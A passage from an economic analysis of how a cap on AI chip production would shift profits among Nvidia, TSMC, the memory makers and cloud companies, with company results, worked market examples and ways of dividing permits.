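| 0.5 | up 31% | up 122% |
| 0.7 | up 14% | up 47% |
| 1 | up 3% | up 7% |
| 1.5 | down 5% | down 16% |
| 2 | down 9% | down 26% |
| 3 | down 13% | down 35% |

The short-run evidence is weak, but it points to the top half of the table, where a moderate cap would be profitable. The long-run elasticity is much less certain and could plausibly be on either side of the dividing line.

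A fixed cap would also cut more deeply over time. If uncapped production tripled each year, as CNAS estimates for computing power, a cap set 20 percent below uncapped output in its first year would be 73 percent below it in the second. Producers could therefore gain at first but lose later, once buyers had adapted and the cap was blocking most of producers' potential sales.

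## Who has earned the most from the AI chip shortage since 2023?

Nvidia earned the most from the shortage through 2025, but memory makers have been catching up fast in 2026. From 2023 to 2025, Nvidia made about $245 billion in operating profit (revenue minus operating costs), TSMC made about $133 billion, and the memory maker SK hynix made about $45 billion. SK hynix then made $62.8 billion in July–September 2026 alone.

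These profits are better evidence of who keeps the money when chips are scarce than of whether scarcity raises profits or a cap would.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

The table gives each company's revenue and operating margin, based on its annual results. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its 2023 figures run to January 2024. Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
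|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $61 billion, 54% | $130 billion, 62% | $216 billion, 60% |
| TSMC | $69 billion, 43% | $90 billion, 46% | $122 billion, 51% |
| SK hynix | 33 trillion won, −24% | 66 trillion won, 35% | 97 trillion won, 49% |
| Samsung's chip division | 67 trillion won, −22% | 111 trillion won, 14% | 130 trillion won, 19% |
| Micron | $16 billion, −37% | $25 billion, 5% | $37 billion, 26% |
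| AMD | $23 billion, 2% | $26 billion, 7% | $35 billion, 11% |

Nvidia's margin slipped in 2025 mainly because of a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips that new US export rules kept it from selling to China. Without the charge, its margin would have been about the same as the year before.

All three memory makers lost money in 2023, although accelerators were already scarce. HBM was still a small part of their business, and they had too much memory for phones and computers. Samsung recovered more slowly than SK hynix, partly because it took much longer to win Nvidia's approval for its HBM. Samsung's chip division also includes a foundry business that was losing money.

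AMD also sells accelerators, but the shortage barely raised its profit margin. Accounting charges from its purchase of the chip designer Xilinx reduced its reported profits, but AMD would be far behind Nvidia even without them. Many customers had written their software for Nvidia's chips and preferred to wait for them.

### Which part was short, and who collected

In 2023 the bottleneck was advanced packaging, which has remained tight for some customers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became a second constraint in 2024, and that May SK hynix said it had already sold all of its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025. By late 2025 the shortage had spread to memory of all kinds and to TSMC's most advanced wafers.

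Scarcity rent does not always go to whoever makes the scarce part. TSMC did most of the packaging that limited AI chip supply in 2023, but it saw no visible windfall. Its operating margin fell to 43 percent, from about 50 percent in 2022. Weak demand for phone and computer chips explains much of the fall, and AI accelerators were still a small part of TSMC's sales.

Nvidia's gross margin, meanwhile, rose from 57 percent to 73 percent, which means its average price went from about 2.3 times its production cost to about 3.7 times. Some of that increase came from a shift in sales from gaming chips toward data center chips, and some came from large write-downs of unsold stock that had lowered the previous year's margin. But Nvidia clearly gained from a shortage in a part of the supply chain that it did not own. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026)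 explains that Nvidia can charge tens of thousands of dollars per chip because supply from TSMC cannot meet demand.

A company can therefore collect scarcity rent only if it controls something scarce and is willing to charge for it. TSMC had that control in 2023 but made limited use of it.

### Why TSMC held back

TSMC's executives have often said on earnings calls that its pricing is "strategic, not opportunistic." Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, made the same point when he promised stable prices in June 2026.

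The company's results fit those statements. Its gross margin rose from 54 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, so its prices rose by about 14 percent relative to its production costs. This figure overstates the price increases, because fuller factories also lower the cost of each wafer.

TSMC's profit margin is steady in bad years as well. In 2023, when SK hynix was selling at a loss, TSMC still kept 43 percent of its revenue as operating profit. Memory from one maker can largely replace memory from another, so its price falls quickly in a glut and rises quickly in a shortage. A processor designed for TSMC's factories is hard to move elsewhere, and designers choose a foundry years before they need its wafers. They might choose differently next time if TSMC raised prices steeply whenever they had no alternative. TSMC gives up some profit to keep their future business by charging less than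 it could, and much of that profit goes to its customers instead.

### Memory makers catch up

In 2026 the companies that made the scarce part charged as much as buyers would pay. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reported that SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won in July–September, 80 percent of its revenue of 104.6 trillion won. That was more than its operating profit for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

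The next table compares SK hynix with Nvidia, whose quarter ended in late October. The 2025 figures for SK hynix are calculated from the growth rates in Nam's report, and all SK hynix figures use the same exchange rate.

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, autumn 2025 | $57.0 billion | $36.0 billion | 63% |
| Nvidia, autumn 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
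| SK hynix, July–September 2025 | $18.4 billion | $8.6 billion | 47% |
| SK hynix, July–September 2026 | $78.8 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |

SK hynix's quarterly profit grew by about $54 billion in a year, and Nvidia's by about $42 billion. SK hynix now earns 81 cents for every dollar Nvidia earns, up from 24 cents a year earlier. Some of SK hynix's profit comes from memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers, but demand from AI data centers is the main reason those products are scarce too.

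So far, memory makers have gained a larger share of the industry's profit, but both they and Nvidia have earned more than ever, at their customers' expense.

SK hynix has also signed long-term sales agreements with 14 large cloud companies that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao sees this as a break, for now, from the memory industry's usual cycle of booms and busts. How much the agreements are worth depends on whether they fix prices. Fixed prices would protect SK hynix from a glut but limit what it could gain from a deeper shortage. If the agreements fix only quantities, it could still raise prices as memory became scarcer.

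Cloud companies would still need the memory makers if they stopped buying Nvidia's chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are all developing their own accelerators, but Fortune points out that these depend on memory from the same three suppliers.

### How memory costs reached Nvidia

Nvidia at first expected to absorb the increase. In November 2025 it still aimed to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s percent range for the next fiscal year, according to a summary by the investment site Alpha Spread. It succeeded for most of that year, and its margin was still about 75 percent in the quarter to October 2026.

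The outlook then worsened. Manufacturing Dive reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the increase had exceeded the company's expectations. In August, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors to expect a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent in the following year. Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, reported that Huang wanted to deliver the bad news all at once. In November, Nvidia forecast an even lower margin of 71 to 72 percent for the quarter ending in January 2027.

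Nvidia has already agreed prices for many of the systems it has yet to deliver and can hardly raise them now, so it has to bear the higher costs until it has filled those orders (박, 2026, *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*). It plans to charge more for new orders, which should bring its gross margin back to 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027.

Accounting adds a second delay, because the cost of the memory Nvidia buys is recorded as inventory and reduces gross margin only when Nvidia sells the finished system. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, found that Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July, and that 78 percent of it was raw materials and unfinished products, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Nvidia was buying scarce memory for its new Vera Rubin systems well before it needed it. The lower margin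 forecast for the January quarter is what one would expect when systems that contain expensive memory sell at prices agreed earlier.

According to Fortune, the contract manufacturers that build servers around Nvidia's chips have told large customers that prices will rise by more than 15 percent in many cases. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027 and vary with chip generation and amount of memory.

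Nvidia's gross margin can fall without reducing its profit per system. Suppose a system costs $25 to make and sells for $100. If memory adds $3.45 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still makes $75, but its gross margin falls from 75 percent to 72.5 percent. If it instead raises the price by 15 percent and ends up with a margin of 72.5 percent, it makes about $83, 11 percent more than before, because the price has risen by $15 and the cost by less than $7. The reported increases apply to whole servers, which include parts that Nvidia does not supply, so its own prices may rise by a different amount. Still, its margin target for fiscal 2028 is consistent with raising prices by as much as its costs rise, or by more.

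For the quarter to January, though, Nvidia's forecast implies that some profit would move from Nvidia to its suppliers. The company expects revenue of $130 billion and operating expenses of about $11 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. At the middle of the forecast margin, its operating profit would be about $82 billion, up from $77.5 billion. But the quarter has an extra week, and per week, revenue would rise by about 4 percent while operating profit would fall by about 2 percent.

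### Nvidia's supply contracts

Nvidia has responded to the shortage by committing to buy far more in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, and 박 names multi-year memory contracts as a main reason. Memory accounted for $160 billion of the commitments in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. The rest covered other components and manufacturing capacity.

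Nvidia would take more than three years to spend $390 billion at the rate it spent on production in its October quarter. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Kress said the agreements run to the end of the decade.

The contracts help Nvidia against rivals that might otherwise get the memory first. They also commit Nvidia to keep buying in a downturn, a promise memory makers lacked in earlier booms. Nvidia has therefore taken on some of the risk of a glut, and the benefit to memory makers does not yet appear in their profits.

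### Price and volume

A producer can increase its profit by earning more on each chip or by selling more chips. A cap would help producers earn more per chip but prevent them from selling more, so it matters which of the two made them rich.

Company accounts do not cleanly separate profits from scarcity pricing and profits from selling more chips, but Nvidia's gross margin offers a clue. Nvidia reported revenue of $35.1 billion and a gross margin of 74.6 percent for the quarter to October 2024. Two years later, its revenue was 3.3 times as large and its margin was 74.8 percent. The increase in margin accounts for less than 1 percent of the growth in gross profit. If Nvidia had raised its prices by 20 percent because of scarcity and its costs per chip had stayed the same, its margin would have reached almost 79 percent.

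Nvidia's prices rose over the period, as each new generation of chips cost more to make and did more work. Its margin stayed steady because prices and unit costs rose in roughly the same proportion. The steady margin suggests that Nvidia gained its scarcity premium early, mostly in 2023, and has since grown by selling more and better chips.

SK hynix's profit grew mostly because its prices rose. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue rose by about 80 trillion won and its operating costs by only about 8 trillion. If costs rose in proportion to the amount of memory it sold, volume grew by about 63 percent and the average price by about 160 percent. Higher prices would then account for about nine-tenths of the increase in profit.

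This split is a rough estimate. Volume may have grown by more than 63 percent because manufacturing improvements lower the cost of each unit of memory, or by less because a shift toward expensive products such as HBM raises it. No plausible correction would make volume the main cause. Micron's figures support this, since its DRAM prices rose far more than its shipments.

### What the shortage implies for a cap

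Prices are high during a shortage because buyers want more chips than producers can make, so high prices do not show that producers would gain by making fewer.

In the invented market from earlier, each chip costs 20 to make and the price is 100 minus the number sold. Suppose producers have capacity for only 30 chips, so they charge 70 and earn 1,500. Demand then grows until the price is 160 minus the number sold, and new factories raise output to 45 chips. The price climbs to 115 and profit nearly triples to 4,275. Higher demand and higher output caused that increase, though someone who saw only the results might credit scarcity. If a cap had held output at 30 chips, the price would have been 130 but profit only 3,300. Producers in this example got rich despite the limit on their output, and they would have earned more with still more factories.

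Nvidia's sales grew enormously while its chips remained scarce. Memory makers have also increased output but still haven't caught up with demand. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reported that demand for Nvidia's products still exceeded supply in December and that Kress, the company's CFO, expected revenue to grow by about 75 percent in fiscal 2028.

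Customers apparently wanted even more. In August, Nvidia was forecasting growth of 70 percent, but Kress said customers' own forecasts pointed to its growth "doubling," in Fortune's paraphrase. If she meant that revenue would double, Nvidia planned to supply about 85 percent of what customers said they wanted. The true gap may be smaller, because buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need.

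The forecast also helps estimate what a cap would cost Nvidia. If all of the 75 percent growth came from selling more chips, and a cap instead held output at this year's level, Nvidia would have to charge about 54 percent more than planned to earn the same gross profit. This assumes its planned gross margin of 72.5 percent. Nvidia could earn that profit only if the price elasticity of demand were below about 1.3 and it kept all of the price increase. The necessary increase would be smaller because some of the forecast growth comes from higher prices, but larger because memory makers and TSMC would also want a share.

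Nothing in the shortage so far shows Nvidia raising prices on that scale. The increases planned for 2027 are much smaller and largely reflect the cost of memory. This could mean customers would refuse to pay much more, or that Nvidia, like TSMC, is charging less than it could.

Memory makers are more likely to profit from a cap, because their customers have already accepted enormous price increases. But the shortage has also raised their profit on each unit, so they would lose more on each unit that a cap stopped them from selling. If SK hynix could avoid all of its operating costs on memory it didn't make, prices would have had to rise by about 5 percent to make up for a 10 percent cut in output at its 2025 margin of 47 percent. At its current margin of 80 percent, they would have to rise by about 9 percent. If its costs were entirely fixed, they would have to rise by 11 percent at either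 margin.

The one real reduction in output during these years came in late 2022 and 2023, when Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all cut memory production to end the glut. DRAM buyers have challenged similar parallel cuts in court before. Prices recovered, and by 2024 all three companies were profitable again, partly because AI companies had also started to buy HBM in large quantities. The episode shows how a cut can help producers who have been selling far too much, but it is weaker evidence about a cap imposed during a boom, when they were already charging several times what the memory cost to make.

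## Who would collect the gain if the cap fell on chips, wafers, memory or packaging?

Scarcity rent goes to whoever controls the thing in shortest supply and is willing to charge for it. A cap on finished accelerators would probably favor Nvidia, a cap on wafers or packaging would favor TSMC, and a cap on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would favor the memory makers. But strong suppliers at other stages could bargain for a share, and customers with fixed-price contracts or governments that sell permits could take the gain instead.

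### One shortage limits the whole chip

An accelerator needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so extra processors are useless without matching memory. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined whether making Nvidia's H200 for China would reduce the supply of other chips. It found that all leading US AI chips compete with the H200 for wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging, and that the scarcest of the three determines how many chips companies can finish. At six stacks of HBM each, 100,000 H200s use enough memory for about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s.

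Huawei has run into the same limit. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, by lambheart, quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had access to enough processor capacity for well over 805,000 Ascend accelerators in a year but too little HBM to use it all.

Suppose an accelerator needs a processor, memory, packaging and design work, each costing 5. As before, the price is 100 minus the number sold. If companies compete at every stage, they sell 80 accelerators at 20 each and earn nothing above cost. A cap of 30 accelerators raises the price to 70, which creates a rent of 50 per accelerator, or 1,500 in all.

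If memory makers hold the permits, they can charge 55 for memory. Companies at the other three stages have to compete for 30 orders, so they still get only 5 each. If designers hold the permits, memory makers have to compete too, so memory sells for 5 and designers keep the 1,500.

Permits have value only if the legal limit is tighter than every physical one. Suppose that before the cap, memory makers can supply enough for only 35 accelerators. Each accelerator sells for 65, the memory for each sells for 50, and memory makers earn 1,575 above cost. If governments then cap accelerators at 30 and give designers the permits, memory is no longer scarce, so memory makers lose the whole 1,575 and designers gain 1,500. If governments had instead capped memory and given its makers the permits, the makers would have lost only 75.

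Where a cap falls therefore matters a great deal to memory makers. SK hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit in its latest quarter, and it could lose much of that profit if a cap made another part of the supply chain scarcer than memory.

### Five places to put a cap

Wafers, memory and packaging differ in how many companies supply them and how much of the supply goes into AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each the four leading US chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use. The table combines its figures with supplier shares from three sources: IFP; *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints; and a Counterpoint Research forecast for 2026 in 권 (2026), *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*.

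| Input | Largest supplier | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, almost 90% | about 11% in 2024 and 2025 |
| HBM | SK hynix, 47% | nearly all in late 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2025 |

If the cap fell on finished accelerators and designers held the permits, Nvidia would probably gain the most, because it sells most of the world's accelerators. But governments might find it easier to count accelerators where TSMC packages them and give TSMC the permits instead. If the cap counted chips rather than computing power, designers would want to make each chip as large as possible. Memory makers and TSMC would then sell more per accelerator, though not necessarily at scarcity prices. Nvidia's B300 already carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200.

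If the cap fell on leading-edge wafers, TSMC would hold most of the permits. IFP reports that demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers was about three times its capacity in late 2025 and that some customers were offering double the regular price. TSMC could therefore charge much more, but if it kept its prices stable, as it has so far, chip designers would collect the gain.

A cap on all leading-edge wafers, rather than only those for AI chips, would at first have hurt phone and computer makers more than AI companies. Epoch AI notes that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. If governments had cut total output by 20 percent in 2025, AI designers could have kept all their wafers, which made up 11 percent of output before the cut, and everyone else would have had about 22 percent fewer. But other customers' share is shrinking, which leaves AI designers less to bid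 away. According to IFP, SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take 86 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2027, up from about 60 percent in 2026.

**HBM.** The three memory makers would hold the permits, and phone makers would not lose any supply, because almost all HBM goes into AI chips. Designers would try to use less HBM per chip, which they already have good reason to do because it made up about two-thirds of their component spending by the end of 2025. In *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, 박 (2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor heard at an August trade show that Nvidia was favoring 8-layer HBM stacks over 12-layer ones so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs. The same number of memory layers makes 50 percent more of the shorter stacks. A cap on HBM would therefore reduce accelerator output by less than memory output, but memory makers would still control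 the scarce input.

If the cap fell on advanced packaging, TSMC would again hold most of the permits, but its customers might claim part of the gain because they book capacity far ahead. Nvidia reserved more than half of TSMC's projected CoWoS output for 2026, according to IFP. If TSMC had to honor such bookings at prices agreed before the cap, Nvidia would collect the gain on the capacity it had booked, much as it profited from the packaging shortage of 2023.

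A cap on new lithography machines would mainly benefit companies that already own some. Suppose existing machines can support production of 25 accelerators a year, and the cap allows enough new machines for 5 more. Accelerators again sell for 70, and the rent is 1,500 a year. Owners of the existing machines could collect 1,250 of that. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines, could collect at most 250 by charging more for new ones, and it would sell fewer machines.

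Such a cap would work slowly because existing factories could keep running, but it could last. If Anyone Builds It recommends stricter limits on equipment than on chips because a factory can make chips for many years, while an AI chip is typically useful for only a few. Buyers would probably pay ASML's higher prices. Epoch AI mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them.

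### When several companies can block a sale

The simple rule assumes that every stage without permits is competitive. In practice, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers all have market power, so a company without permits could still demand part of the rent.

Suppose memory makers hold the 30 permits and negotiate as a group, and a single foundry makes all the processors. Neither side can earn any of the 50 per accelerator without the other. If they split it equally, each side gets 25, and memory and processors each sell for 30. If a single designer also has to agree and the three split it equally, each gets about 17.

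The split also depends on what each side could earn if the talks failed. Suppose memory makers could use the same capacity to make ordinary memory and earn 20 above cost. They would accept no less than 20, which leaves 30 to divide with the foundry. If the two sides split that equally, memory makers get 35 and the foundry gets 15.

Memory makers have used this alternative in 2026. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found that HBM was selling for about the same price as ordinary memory, although it is much harder to make. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described South Korean reports that SK hynix was slowing its shift to HBM4, the newest generation, and moving capacity to ordinary memory. Designers who wanted HBM had to pay enough to make it worth producing. The research firm TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 121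 percent in 2027, according to 권. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026) reported that SK hynix has agreed prices and volumes for that year with its main customers, and that its chief financial officer expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary memory to narrow significantly.

A cap could weaken that alternative. Each gigabyte of HBM that producers stopped making would free enough capacity for three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory. If that extra supply lowered the profit on ordinary memory from 20 to 5 in the example, the memory makers' share of the rent would fall from 35 to 27.5.

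Large buyers have bargaining power of their own because they can take their orders elsewhere. Cantor heard that SK hynix was charging Nvidia $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40. These figures are secondhand, and other reports suggest lower prices, but it would make sense for the largest customer to pay the lowest price. A cap on HBM would weaken Nvidia's threat to switch suppliers, because rival memory makers would have no permits to spare. A cap on accelerators could instead leave all three memory makers with spare capacity, which would make the threat more effective than it is now.

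### Capacity left idle

A cap at one stage can leave factories idle at the others. Suppose packaging an accelerator costs 5, with 3 going toward building the plant and 2 toward running it. Several rival packagers have built capacity for 60 accelerators, but a cap on memory limits output to 30. They compete for the remaining orders until the price of packaging falls to 2, the least they can accept without losing money on each job.

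Memory makers can then charge 58 instead of 55, and their gain rises from 1,500 to 1,590. The packagers lose the 180 they spent on their plants. Half of that loss goes to memory makers through lower packaging prices, and the other half is what the packagers spent on plants that now stand idle.

TSMC faces so little competition in packaging that it wouldn't have to cut its prices that far, but its packaging equipment would still have few other uses. Its wafer factories are more flexible. IFP notes that TSMC's advanced production processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and phone and computer companies could take some of the wafers that AI companies no longer needed. The larger AI's share of TSMC's output before a cap, the harder it would be to replace the lost orders.

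Ordinary memory would also sell at first. In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) cite a forecast from the research firm IDC that smartphone shipments will fall 16.7 percent in 2026 and the average phone's price will rise 27.6 percent. Many of those lost sales could return if memory became cheaper. Memory makers would sell more but earn less on each gigabyte, so a cap on accelerators could lower prices across their whole business.

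### Prices fixed before the cap

Contracts can pass the rent on to customers. If designers hold the permits but have already promised to sell accelerators to cloud companies for 20 each, the cloud companies get 30 accelerators worth 70 apiece, so they collect the entire rent of 1,500 and producers gain nothing.

Cloud companies can then charge their customers the market price for computing. IFP found that the typical price to rent an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, even as Nvidia's sales of that generation of chips collapsed. The increase went to companies that already owned H200s.

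How much protection buyers have depends on their contract terms. In February 2026, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Reportedly Shift to Short-Term, Post-Settlement Deals* described memory contracts that adjust the price afterward to match the market. Under those terms, the seller would collect any rent that a cap created.

By summer, customers were signing much longer agreements. The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026) reported that many run for three to five years and include price floors or formulas. Samsung expects such deals to cover 60 to 70 percent of its memory capacity in the medium to long term. A price floor protects the seller in a glut without limiting what it can charge in a shortage, when a ceiling would protect the buyer. Micron's agreements reportedly have both. Kim and Song (2026) explain in *Five-Year Memory Chip Contract to Boost Revenue Stability*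 that even at the floor price, Micron would earn a higher gross margin than in the best quarter of any past boom. According to TrendForce, the ceiling for existing products is the market price from the second quarter of 2026. If a cap on output pushed market prices above that level, Micron would keep its already high profits on those products, but its contract customers would collect the additional gain.

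SK hynix has already missed part of a price increase because it had signed HBM contracts before prices rose. In the second quarter of 2026, its share of DRAM revenue was 26 percent, barely ahead of Micron's 25 percent. The Star reported that Counterpoint partly blamed those contracts. Others put more weight on the large share of HBM in SK hynix's sales. In August, 东方财富网's *HBM现货价格飙至长协五倍* (2026) put the price of HBM for immediate delivery at about five times the long-term contract price. Few buyers pay that much, because long-term contracts tie up most of the supply.

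Contract prices do not always hold. SK hynix has reportedly reopened talks with some customers to raise its HBM prices, according to 권. Buyers also renegotiate when conditions turn against them. Kim and Song write that AMD paid the foundry GlobalFoundries $320 million in 2012 to get out of part of a commitment to buy wafers. Many recent memory agreements have take-or-pay clauses, which make customers pay for chips they decide not to take. Those clauses would do little for a memory maker if a cap stopped it from delivering. As old contracts expired, permit holders could charge more in new ones.

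### Permits as a way to divide the money

Governments could decide how the gain is split by issuing permits at more than one stage of production. US officials designed such a system for Alaska's crab fisheries, where boats had been racing to catch a limited quota. In 2002, the season for one type of king crab lasted only 68 hours. *Rationalization of the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands crab fisheries* (Fina, 2005) describes a plan that gave shares of the catch to boat owners and captains, and separate shares to the companies that process crab. Boats that did not process their own catch had to deliver 90 percent of it to companies with processing shares. They could sell the other 10 percent to any processor, which gave them some bargaining power, and arbitrators would settle price disputes.

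A chip cap could require one permit for the processor and another for the memory. TSMC and the memory makers would each have a guaranteed role, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the rent between them.

In Alaska's crab fishery, much of the money went to people who owned shares of the catch, whether or not they fished. Hakai Magazine's *Choosing Winners and Losers in Alaska’s Crab Fishery* reported that many owners lease their shares to working crews. One fisherman said the lease payments could take more than half of annual profits. If chip permits were tradable, a company could likewise stop making chips and earn its income by leasing out its permits.

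Governments could also sell the permits. If producers compete at every stage in the invented market, they will bid the price of each permit up to 50, and the government will collect the full 1,500. The producers then earn no more than they did without a cap.

That works less well when producers have market power. Krishna's *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (1988) studies governments that limit imports and auction the licenses. If a few foreign companies supply the product, the auction raises no money unless the limit is quite strict, because the suppliers can raise their prices. The same could happen if governments sold permits to buyers of AI chips. Suppose a single company makes all the accelerators, buyers need a permit for each one, and only 30 permits exist. The company can charge 70, the most buyers will pay for an accelerator and permit together. The permits are then worth nothing,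 and the company keeps the whole 1,500.

A fixed fee would be harder to avoid. If the government charged this monopolist 20 for each accelerator, the monopolist would still sell 30, and the government would collect 600. With a higher fee, selling fewer than 30 would be more profitable than selling up to the cap, so a fee can take only part of a monopolist's gain without reducing output further. If producers competed, a fee of 50 would take all of their gain and still leave output at 30.

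Governments might also earn more from license auctions by sharing the proceeds with suppliers. In a related paper, Krishna showed that suppliers have less reason to raise their prices if they receive part of the license revenue, so an auction that would otherwise earn nothing can bring in money.

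## How would a cap divide sales among Nvidia, its rivals and the cloud companies' own chips?

If governments divided a cap among chip designers in proportion to their recent sales of computing power, Nvidia would get about two-thirds of the permits and Google about a fifth. A designer that had not yet sold a chip would get nothing. Using a different rule to divide the cap, or a different unit to measure it, would change those shares considerably.

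### Who sells the computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The table shows shipments in the last quarter of 2025, taken from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Designer | H100 equivalents | Share |
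|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The table leaves out smaller designers such as Microsoft, Meta, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data estimates that the designers it doesn't track account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Nvidia had fewer large rivals in 2023. AMD's MI300X came out in December of that year, and Amazon's Trainium2 followed in late 2024. Epoch AI's figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most others, so they overstate Nvidia's early lead. Google's spending on TPUs rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to about $12 billion in 2025, roughly as fast as Nvidia's revenue.

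Google's share has been less steady in 2026. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. If total industry sales followed the trend in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Google's share rose from about 14 percent in the second quarter to about 22 percent in the third.

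Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, is also shipping more custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for a single quarter, more than it earned from AI chips in all of fiscal 2025. Both figures include networking chips.

### What to count

The next table shows how the same cap would split among four American designers if it were measured in different units. The first two rows cover the last quarter of 2025, and the others cover the whole year. Most of the chip counts are rough conversions from computing power. The wafer and memory shares come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data.

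| Unit | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 55% | about 25% | about 5% | about 15% |
| Computing operations | 68% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| Packaging wafers | 67% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| HBM, by value | 77% | 9% | 8% | 7% |

Amazon's share would be three times as large if governments counted chips instead of operations, because a Trainium2 does only about two-thirds as much work as an H100. Nvidia would do best if governments counted memory. Its B300 performs a similar number of operations to Google's TPU v7 but has 50 percent more memory than the TPU's 192 gigabytes (Tom's Hardware, *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, 2026). The table somewhat exaggerates this advantage, because Epoch AI includes memory that Nvidia has in stock but has no such figure for Google or Amazon.

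A cap on all leading-edge wafers would also cover companies that make no AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone used more of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined, so Apple could claim a large quota. A cap on HBM would miss a few accelerators, including those of Cerebras, that need no HBM because they keep their working data in memory on the processor itself.

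Governments would have to define "one chip." Nvidia's Jensen Huang once said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Most people would have said three million. If governments counted his way, Nvidia's recorded past sales of Blackwell would double.

### Bigger chips under the same limit

If the cap limited the number of chips, designers would make bigger ones, for a reason the economist Rodney Falvey gave in *The Composition of Trade within Import-Restricted Product Categories* (1979). An import quota adds the same amount to the price of every unit, so expensive varieties become cheaper relative to basic ones, and buyers shift toward them. Japanese carmakers later moved toward costlier models under a limit on the number of cars they could sell in the United States.

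Requiring a permit for each chip could turn Amazon's chips from a cheaper source of computing power than Nvidia's into a more expensive one. A Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, or $6,000 per H100 equivalent. Nvidia's B300 sells for around $43,000 and does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so it costs about $17,000 per H100 equivalent. If each chip also needed a permit worth $20,000, the Trainium2 would cost $36,000 per H100 equivalent and the B300 only $25,000. A permit priced by computing operations would add the same amount per H100 equivalent to both, so the Trainium2 would stay cheaper.

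Falvey assumed that many sellers compete. A dominant seller such as Nvidia already chooses the product mix that earns it the most, so a quota's effect on that mix is harder to predict. But Nvidia has favored its more valuable products when supplies were short. IFP cites reports that Nvidia canceled new gaming GPUs for 2026 and was expected to cut production of some existing models by 30 to 40 percent, which would free memory for AI chips.

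More powerful chips also weaken a cap meant to slow AI. Google's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. If a cap had held the number of TPUs at its second-quarter level, the switch to more powerful chips would still have raised total computing power by about 21 percent. Regulators concerned with AI capabilities would therefore have good reason to count operations instead of chips, although designers could still make each operation more useful by adding memory or faster connections.

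### Past sales, capacity or a reserve

Suppose a leading designer sold 60 chips last year and a challenger sold 20. This year the leader could make 80 and the challenger 40, but a cap limits the total to 90.

| Rule | Leader | Challenger | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
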